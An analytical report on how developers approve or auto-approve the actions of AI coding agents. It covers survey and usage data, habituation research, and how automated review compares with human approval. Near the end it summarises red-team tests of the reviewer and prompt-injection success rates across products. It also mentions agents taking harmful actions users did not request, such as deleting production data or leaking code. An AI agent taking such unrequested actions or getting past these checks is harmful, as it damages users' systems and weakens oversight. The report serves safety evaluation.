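| Product | Date | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Sessions on full auto-approve, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| Claude Code | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Sessions on full auto-approve, users who had reached 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | Active command-line users who had written a shell allow rule | 49.5% |
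| Claude Code | June 2026 | Users who had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Kiro | One week, published November 2026 | Interactive command-line sessions that started with trust-all-tools | 13.4% |
| Claude Code | Published March 2026 | Permission prompts that users approved | 93% |
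| Claude Code | Published August 2026 | Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Kiro | One week, published November 2026 | Permission prompts that users approved | 97.1% |

The share of sessions that use a mode can differ greatly from the share of people who use it. Suppose ten programmers use an agent for a week. One runs 30 sessions, all in bypass mode, and the other nine run 10 each in Manual mode. Bypass mode accounts for 30 of 120 sessions, or 25%, but only 10% of the programmers use it. In real use, auto-approval's share of sessions is probably also higher than its share of people, because the people who run the most sessions are also the most likely to auto-approve.

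The 62% figure, by contrast, overstates regular use because it includes anyone who has ever used either option. A person who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` counts the same as someone who works in bypass mode every day. Anthropic doesn't report the two groups separately, and no figure in the table isolates session-only approvals.

### Allow rules and bypass mode in mid-2026

Anthropic also reports how broad the rules are among the 49.5% who had written a shell rule. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, 48% of users have a very broad rule and only about 1.5% have written only narrow ones. If they are percentages of those with a rule, about 24% of all users have a very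 broad rule.

The share of users with at least one saved rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth would happen even if nobody's attitude changed, because saved rules don't expire and people have more chances to write one the longer they use the product.

Kiro's 13.4% is about half of Claude Code's 25%, but this is only weak evidence that Kiro's users are more cautious. Giri and Raina took the figure from one week of what they call internal data, and they don't say whether the sessions belonged to customers or to Amazon's own staff. The figure also excludes sessions in which users avoided prompts by pre-approving tools in a custom agent. Giri and Raina add that many users turned trust-all on after repeated prompts interrupted them.

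### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

In Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, newer users used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also stopped the agent while it was working more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

People who trust the agent more also stop it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent partway through. Experienced users let it run, watch, and step in when it goes wrong.

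This explanation is plausible, but a little algebra suggests that it is incomplete. Let *a* be the share of turns that users interrupt on full auto-approve, and *m* the share they interrupt when they approve actions by hand. If experience changed only the mix of the two, and sessions of both kinds had equally many turns, then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 0.05

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 0.09

The solution is *a* = 0.21 and *m* = 0.01, so people on auto-approve would have to interrupt about one turn in five, and people approving by hand one in a hundred. That gap is hard to believe. It is more likely that experienced users interrupt more often whether they use auto-approve or approve by hand. Anthropic suggests this may be because they take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when the agent needs help.

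The study also compares different people at different stages, so its curve may not show how any one person's behaviour changes over time. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people who never wanted that setting and eventually changed it.

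An outside dataset gives an interruption rate close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had chosen to log their work with agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. The true rate may be higher, because the dataset excludes sessions in which the user discarded all of the agent's work. Also, about 16% of the sessions come from one project, which develops the logging tool.

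### What users interrupt for

Whether interruptions can replace confirmation prompts depends on why people interrupt. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The second most common was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some people stopped the agent because they had received enough help. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interrupted turns broke off as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

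Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and got similar answers. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

People who interrupt are therefore mostly steering the work. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, which seems right for a long task that is drifting off course. Interrupting is less useful against a single bad command, because a command like `git push` can finish within seconds, before someone watching the screen has understood it.

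Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. These shares total more than 100%, so at least ten people do both. About a fifth (20.6%) approve requests by default, while 22.4% refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time.

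Individuals differ widely around the overall averages. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of activity, from testing to planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This suggests that a programmer who uses bypass mode for one kind of work will probably give agents a lot of freedom in other kinds too, although the survey measured autonomy on a five-point scale, not the use of permission modes.

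Both surveys recruited volunteers, partly through professional networks and LinkedIn, so their percentages can't be generalized to all developers.

### Counting rules in public repositories

Some developers publish their settings files along with their code, so anyone can check some of the vendors' claims about allow rules. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 local Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects and published its count in January, five months before the date of Anthropic's figures.

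| Rule in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Allow any `find` command (searches for files) | 29.0% |
| Allow any `rm` command (deletes files) | 22.2% |
| Allow any `curl` command (transfers data over the network) | 21.3% |
| Allow any `git push` | 19.7% |
| Allow any Python program | 14.5% |
| Allow any Node program (JavaScript) | 14.4% |
| Allow any `bash` command (starts another shell) | 2.6% |
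| Any deny rule at all | 1.1% |

Some files contain both the Python and the Node rule, so between 14.5% and 28.9% of files have at least one of the two. This helps a little in interpreting Anthropic's ambiguous 43%. If that figure is a share of people with rules, about 21% of all users had an interpreter rule, which falls within UpGuard's range, but if it is a share of all users, it is far above that range. The comparison is imperfect because UpGuard counted files and Anthropic counted people. One person can have a file in each of several projects, and needs only one broad rule to be included in Anthropic's count.

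UpGuard's sample is also unusual. Claude Code's local settings are meant for the developer's own machine, and people normally keep them out of shared projects. Those who publish them may be less careful in general and so have broader rules than average.

UpGuard treats the `find` rule as dangerous because `find` has an option, `-exec`, that runs any other program. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) at first did the same in *Scanning the Harness*, but withdrew 62 findings after noticing in Anthropic's documentation that a wildcard rule for `find` doesn't approve commands that use `-exec` or `-delete`. They checked the documentation in September, so it may not describe the version people were running in January. If it does, the most common rule in UpGuard's table mostly just lets the agent search.

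Kapner and colleagues found far fewer broad rules than UpGuard. Of 2,660 public agent setups, 67 (2.5%) had a settings entry that allowed any shell command or gave broad access to a program that can run others, such as an interpreter. Most of the setups had no file in which such a rule could appear. Among the 533 that had settings or hooks, the share was 12.6%. Their search also favoured projects that advertise or distribute agent tools, whose owners expect strangers to read their files and have a reason to tidy them first.

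Some approvals come from add-on skills that a user installs. Kapner and colleagues found 101 setups with a skill that pre-approves a broad set of tools. In Claude Code, this kind of approval lasts until the user's next message. In total, 165 setups (6.2%) contained a broad approval in a skill or in the settings. All of these figures count what the files contain, and a rule in a public project may never have applied to anyone's session.

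Only 1.1% of UpGuard's files, about 200, had a deny rule, yet 53% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they restrict what agents can access, and 50.5% of those who answered the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they set limits in advance. Some respondents will have used a sandbox, an organisation's policy or a settings file that UpGuard didn't collect. Others may have meant only that they had given the model an instruction.

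A saved approval can also contain a secret. In *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, the security company Lakera reports scanning about 46,500 packages on npm, a public code registry. It found a local Claude Code settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files contained credentials. One allowlist entry held a username, a password and an email address.

Public files don't show how many people use bypass mode, because a project's own settings can't turn it on and the command-line flag leaves no rule in the project. The vendors' own records are almost the only source for that figure.

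### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from 93% in its March article. Kiro's rate is 97.1%. Approval rates depend on what the agent proposes as well as on how carefully people check, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading the prompts.

Let *h* be the share of prompts that propose something harmful, *f* the share of harmless actions that the user refuses, and *m* the share of harmful actions that the user approves. The approval rate is then

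(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *hm*

Two very different users can end up with the same result:

| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who misses every harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that propose something harmful (*h*) | 3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless actions refused (*f*) | 0% | 3% |
| Harmful actions approved (*m*) | 0% | 100% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The second user still refuses 3% of prompts, perhaps because the agent has chosen a clumsy approach or the user would rather run the command personally. Telling these two users apart requires knowing which proposed actions were harmful, and ordinary usage logs don't record that.

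Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many people click by reflex. It points out that the same users reject the agent's plans far more often. This shows that they are willing to refuse, but a plan gives them many more things to disagree with than a request to run `npm test` does. They might well reject more plans even if they read every prompt with the same care.

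The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic gives neither a sample size nor a collection period for either figure. Refusals fell from 7 in 100 prompts to 3, which may mean that users became less vigilant, but the prompts may also have changed. If newer models propose fewer bad actions, approvals go up even if users are just as careful. Allow rules have the opposite effect. Once someone chooses "don't ask again" for a command they always approve, those easy approvals are no longer counted, and the remaining prompts should be the more doubtful ones.

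### After the default changed

All of Anthropic's adoption figures predate 14 August 2026, when Claude Code's default began to change from Manual to auto mode. A new count of sessions with automatic review would therefore include people who simply kept the default as well as those who wanted fewer prompts. The share of sessions in bypass mode may also have changed, since auto mode is an easier way to avoid most prompts.

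Counts of people who turned confirmations off also miss those who avoid prompts by choosing an editor such as Cursor, whose agent changes files without asking.

Much less data is available on agents that work in browsers and connected accounts, and the June figures cover only Claude Code. The closest available data is a sample of 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's February study, made by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. A model classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper limits.

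Almost half of those calls were for software engineering, and the sample can't be grouped by session or user. It doesn't measure how often people choose "Allow all for this website" in Chrome or "Always allow" for an email connector. Anthropic doubts that programmers' habits will carry over directly to other fields, because code is easy to test before release. Where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower or to take a different form.

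## Why do people approve actions without reading them?

Approval rates can't show whether people read the prompts they answer. In mid-2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve actions without looking closely, and Salerno and colleagues asked developers what affects whether they look closely.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of these, 130 (64%) said they often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

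The same people tend to have several of these habits. If the seven habits were independent, about 81% of developers would have at least one, even at the lowest rate of 21% each (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual figure is 64%.

This fits the survey's finding that the autonomy people give agents depends far more on the developer than on the type of work. Together, developer and type of work leave 70.3% of the variation unexplained, which may reflect measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular kinds of work. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, but were no more likely to use other safeguards.

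Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the careful reviewers' odds of doing this runs from 59% lower than the others' to 42% higher.

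Wu and colleagues point out that a code reviewer looks at a finished change and can come back to it later, while someone answering an approval prompt has to predict, in the middle of a task, what a command will do. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed, were more careful than others with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also get more prompts. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds were still 2.8 times as high for developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice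 (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). But the researchers had no count of the prompts each person saw, so exposure to prompts could still explain the association.

The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They recruited participants through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. Participants could receive $6. The researchers first removed 122 submissions for duplicates, failed attention checks and similar problems, including five in which the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. They then removed 251 that were completed in less than 13 minutes, though the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. Finally, they read the remaining submissions individually and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

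Only a quarter of the social-media submissions were kept, compared with 87% of those from Prolific. The main results were in the same direction in both groups. But people who rush through surveys may also rush through permission prompts, so the time limit could have removed some of the least careful approvers and made the 64% figure too low.

These figures all also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allowlists, which change the prompts a person sees. They also caution that approving without close review can be reasonable. Someone who approves `npm test` for the fiftieth time in their own project may be making a good decision.

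### What makes people allow or refuse

Salerno and colleagues interviewed people in five countries between June and August 2026, then turned the recurring themes into survey questions. They recruited unpaid survey respondents through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media.

| Effect on the decision | Kind of request or situation | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
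| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| | A tool or vendor they trust | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards on risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | A request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator rights | 56.1% |
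| | Deletion | 23.4% |

People can apply these sensible rules only to requests they have read. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Some look only for particular details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Most said they check more carefully when a request would raise the agent's privileges or write or delete data (76.6%), or when they didn't expect the request (63.6%).

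Skimming for warning signs would catch `rm -rf` or `sudo`, but not a `git push` that contains a stolen password.

The answers also depended on the wording of the question. Although 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. Some respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think that figure is probably too low, since people may not notice or admit the change.

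Several interviewees described approvals that reflected little of what they wanted. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. These accounts support the researchers' advice not to treat repeated approvals as settled preferences. They are good evidence that people approve out of tiredness or haste, but they can't show what share of approvals are given for these reasons.

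Phone users have also accepted permissions they didn't want. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a field study of 36 people, found that at least 80% of them would have preferred to block at least one of their apps' permission requests.

### Five explanations

Not reading a prompt can be a reasonable choice. Let *h* be the share of prompts that propose something harmful, *d* the chance that reading a harmful prompt reveals the problem, *L* the cost of the harm, and *c* the cost of reading one prompt. Reading is worthwhile on average if

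*h* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, and a user who spends ten seconds reading each prompt catches half of the harmful ones. The user then has to read for about five and a half hours, or 2,000 prompts, to prevent one harmful action. That is a poor use of time if the harm is a bad edit that git can reverse, but a very good one if it is the loss of a customer database.

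Four of the usual explanations for careless approval involve a change in one of these quantities, or in the user's estimate of it. Habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition, is different because attention can fade even when reading is still worthwhile.

| Explanation | What changes | What should make people read again |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention fades with repetition | A rest, or a prompt that looks different |
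| Prompts too technical to judge | *d* is low | A prompt that shows what the action will do |
| Trust built on experience | The user's estimate of *h* falls | Learning about agents' mistakes |
| Time pressure | *c* rises | More time |
| Belief that mistakes can be undone | The user's estimate of *L* falls | An action that can't be reversed |

### Habituation on phones and in browsers

Most of these ideas come from research on older kinds of prompt. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and watched 24 others install an app. In both groups, about 17% looked at the list. Ten of the 24 knew about the list but didn't look at it, and three of those ten volunteered that they used to. One woman had stopped worrying about apps that request her location because so many of them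 did.

Stories like these suggest habituation but don't establish it, because people also ignore warnings they don't understand or don't believe. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviewed eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings and found that seven had only inferred habituation from this kind of behaviour.

They then ran an experiment that comes much closer to isolating it. Students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones for three working weeks, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Each app came with a permission warning. The students had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on the list. The 102 who took part for at least half the period saw about five warnings each weekday.

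At the start of the experiment, students rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end, they rejected 64%. The rate fell to 55% among students randomly assigned to warnings that always looked the same, and to 76% among those assigned to warnings whose appearance kept changing.

The two groups' warnings differed only in appearance, and changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline (21 of 32 percentage points). Growing trust can't easily explain the gap between the groups, because both had the same chance to learn that nothing bad happened after they installed a forbidden app. The remaining 11 points could also be habituation, or boredom, or a growing belief that the apps were safe. Confusion is an unlikely cause, since the quiz showed that every student knew which permissions were forbidden.

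Rejections also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings, as habituation predicts. The participants were students working for course credit, so the exact percentages may differ for professionals at work.

Repeated warnings can keep their effect. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's security certificate. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, while many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes in a site's setup.

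Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often and more quickly than other certificate errors. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. The same pattern would appear if users had learned from experience that this error was usually harmless, and the study's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Prompts too technical to judge

Many people who did look at Android's permission list couldn't have used it. Felt and colleagues gave survey respondents three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 people got all three right. One permission let an app place phone calls and appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people knew that it allowed calls, and 27 thought it allowed charges to their credit card.

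Android later began asking for permissions while the app was running, which gave people more context, and they refused some requests. In a six-week study of 157 users, participants accepted 84% of requests (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017, *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*). But the wording was still hard to interpret. According to *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), only 6.1% of users could accurately tell from the system's own information what a group of permissions covered.

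Agents' approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it found. Some of the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected also involve prompts that gave the user too little information.

Unclear prompts can cause bad approvals even without fatigue. A rested expert whose first prompt of the day is a request to run an unfamiliar script still can't tell from it what the script does. Vance's students, by contrast, knew the right answer but increasingly failed to give it. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that unclear prompts and habituation are separate causes of bad approvals.

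Unclear prompts may also make people stop reading, but this is less certain. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to always allow actions, but they studied reports of damage, not how users' attention changed.

### Trust or habit?

Trust is hard to separate from habituation because both grow with experience. Someone who has seen an agent behave well for a month has a reason to check less, but has also seen many similar prompts and may be approving them out of habit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

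Browser research shows that familiarity with a site affects how people respond to warnings, independently of how many warnings they see. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but responded less predictably to warnings about sites they already knew.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate trust from habit in a related task, reviewing code that agents had submitted to public projects. They followed 400 people, who wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

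The reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' submissions hadn't become shorter either.

Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, because people who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say than one who wants it fixed, so comments would fall along with objections even if everyone read just as carefully. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly spend less effort on its work. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that if it did, the extra approvals could be justified.

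Wu and colleagues found that people who knew about incidents involving agents were less careful about approving actions than those who didn't. This counts against only the simplest version of the trust explanation, that people approve carelessly because they think agents in general are safe. People can believe that agents in general are risky and still trust the one they use every day.

### Deadlines and the undo button

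One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result and ship it. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. That answer combines three causes, so we can't tell from it how much time pressure alone matters.

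Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say this (a correlation of 0.22). Demanding interruptions may cause careless approvals, or people who struggle to understand the code may find every interruption harder. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving similar people the same prompts with different deadlines, which neither survey did.

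Some people also approve actions without reading them because they believe mistakes can be undone. One interviewee who was wary of deletions relied on backups and git to recover from mistakes, and others paid less attention to prompts when the agent worked in a sandbox. This is reasonable if the backup can reverse the action or the sandbox contains its effects.

People don't seem to match their attention to the stakes very well. Wu and colleagues' sample included 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Perhaps their employers had other safeguards, or their agents worked only on test copies. Still, if the possible harm from a mistake were the main influence on how closely people read, these developers should have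 been among the most careful.

### How an agent's prompts differ

The older studies probably understate how fast attention fades when people work with agents. The students in Vance's experiment saw about five warnings a day, and their performance dropped within three weeks. A day's rest partly restored their attention, but a user who faces hundreds of prompts in a session, as Zhong and colleagues describe, is unlikely to get that rest.

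An agent's requests are also more varied than an Android app's. Android had 134 permissions when Felt and colleagues studied it, each with a fixed label that a patient user could learn. A shell command can be almost any text, and the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another.

The experiment by Vance and colleagues suggests that changing a warning's content isn't enough to keep people alert. One group of students saw warnings that always looked the same but listed different permissions for each app, and by the end they still missed almost half of the forbidden ones. Coding agents similarly show each new command in an identical box.

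The third difference is that the agent writes its requests during the task, so each one tends to look like the next step. *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement* (2021), which covered 1,719 Android users, found that people were more likely to refuse a request they didn't expect. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues also said they look harder when something surprises them. An agent's overreach often isn't surprising, because each step looks like part of the job. Refusing a request may also stop the work immediately, whereas a phone user who rejects one app can usually install another.

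Firefox's success with malware warnings is a poor guide to how people will treat an agent's permission prompts. A browser shows a malware warning because it has evidence of danger, whereas an agent usually shows a prompt because no rule covers the action, and most such actions are harmless. Chrome's certificate warnings are a closer match. They were often false alarms, and users mostly clicked through them.

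Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. To test this, researchers have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people catch, because a survey can't distinguish a missed danger from a harmless action that someone sensibly approved without a close look. Experiments of this kind have found that people catch fewer harmful requests as a session goes on.

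## Is automatic review safer than asking the user?

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

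The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two inner cells follow by subtraction. The sample is large enough that sampling error is small, with 95% intervals of about 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode.

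The testers would also have added very little as a second check. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116), so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed about the same throughout. But tiredness explains only a small part of the gap between people and auto mode. If all the testers had done as well as the early group, they would have refused about 179 commands, far fewer than the 937 that auto mode blocked.

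The decline may not all be fatigue either. Each tester saw one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the study chose the moment at random. If it didn't, people who approve everything instantly may be overrepresented in the later group, because they get through more prompts. The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues followed the same students for three weeks, so it is better evidence that individuals get worse.

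### Would people do better on their own projects?

Programmers working on their own projects would probably do better than the testers did. They know which commands are normal there and have something to lose if one goes wrong. The testers had neither that knowledge nor that incentive, and they may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to allow a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the 910 approvals may have reflected that judgement rather than a failure to read the request.

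Other conditions should have helped the testers. The command was clearly dangerous, and people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

To match auto mode, people would have to catch dangerous commands on their own projects about six and a half times as often as the testers did. The experiment can't rule that out, but other evidence makes it hard to believe. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one type of action without close review, and that developers whose systems could cause physical or medical harm were no more careful than the rest.

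Showing each person only one planted command doesn't bias the average catch rate, but the results can't show whether a few careful people catch nearly everything or everyone catches about one in seven. A company would need to know which is true before assigning its most careful staff to approvals.

The vendor's role is a minor concern, since it only had to record a yes or a no. The choice of commands matters more, and Anthropic's post doesn't list them. If they resembled the entries on auto mode's own block list, the reviewer had an advantage it would lack against less familiar dangers. The post also doesn't describe the testers' programming experience.

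The experiment also measures only how often harmful commands get through, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, while users refuse about 3% of prompts for all reasons. These figures come from separate data, and the March figure is for an older version of the reviewer, so they are only a rough check on whether auto mode blocks too much.

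A test that compares answers to one prompt also misses some differences between the two modes. In Manual mode, many dangerous commands run without a prompt, because about half of command-line users have written an allow rule for shell commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so its safety advantage should be larger in practice. But auto mode also lets the agent edit project files without review, while a user in Manual mode can refuse a bad edit.

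People may also give an agent more to do when it rarely stops, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. But at the experiment's miss rates, an agent in auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one in Manual mode before the same number got through (910 ÷ 116). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. That doesn't imply such an increase in dangerous commands, because the same amount of work with fewer pauses would produce the same figure.

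### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm the user had requested.

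Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more for severity, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. To get closer to that, let *F* be the share of all sessions that the pipeline flags in each mode. The rate of harmful sessions it finds is then

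Manual: 0.063 × *F*(manual)

Auto: 0.024 × *F*(auto)

Auto mode has a lower rate of harmful sessions only if the pipeline flags its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (0.063 ÷ 0.024). If it flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto sessions, it would find 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. The flagging rates could plausibly differ, because longer sessions contain more actions that could trigger a flag. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates or the number of sessions in either group.

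Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Some use auto mode for routine work and approve by hand when mistakes would be serious. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that when a session touches production infrastructure, he switches out of auto mode and checks each call himself. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm simply because they contain more production work.

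The grading may also be more likely to miss harm in auto mode than in manual sessions. The grading model had to decide how clearly the user had asked for an action, which is also where auto mode's reviewer most often goes wrong. If both models make the same mistake, the reviewer allows a harmful action because it seems authorised, and the grader leaves it out of the count for the same reason.

The field comparison's result is in the same direction as the experiment's, and it involved real users and damage, which the experiment did not. But its selection problems are serious enough that it wouldn't establish much without the experiment.

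### What outside testers found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic never saw.

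Across both sets, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, it caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. If that set also started at 12%, its new miss rate would be

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.078

or just under 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks that Anthropic couldn't tune against. Anthropic cautions that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

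Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested prompt injection in July 2026 on commission from Anthropic. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each in Claude Code and Codex. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
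| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Full Access | 19.03% |

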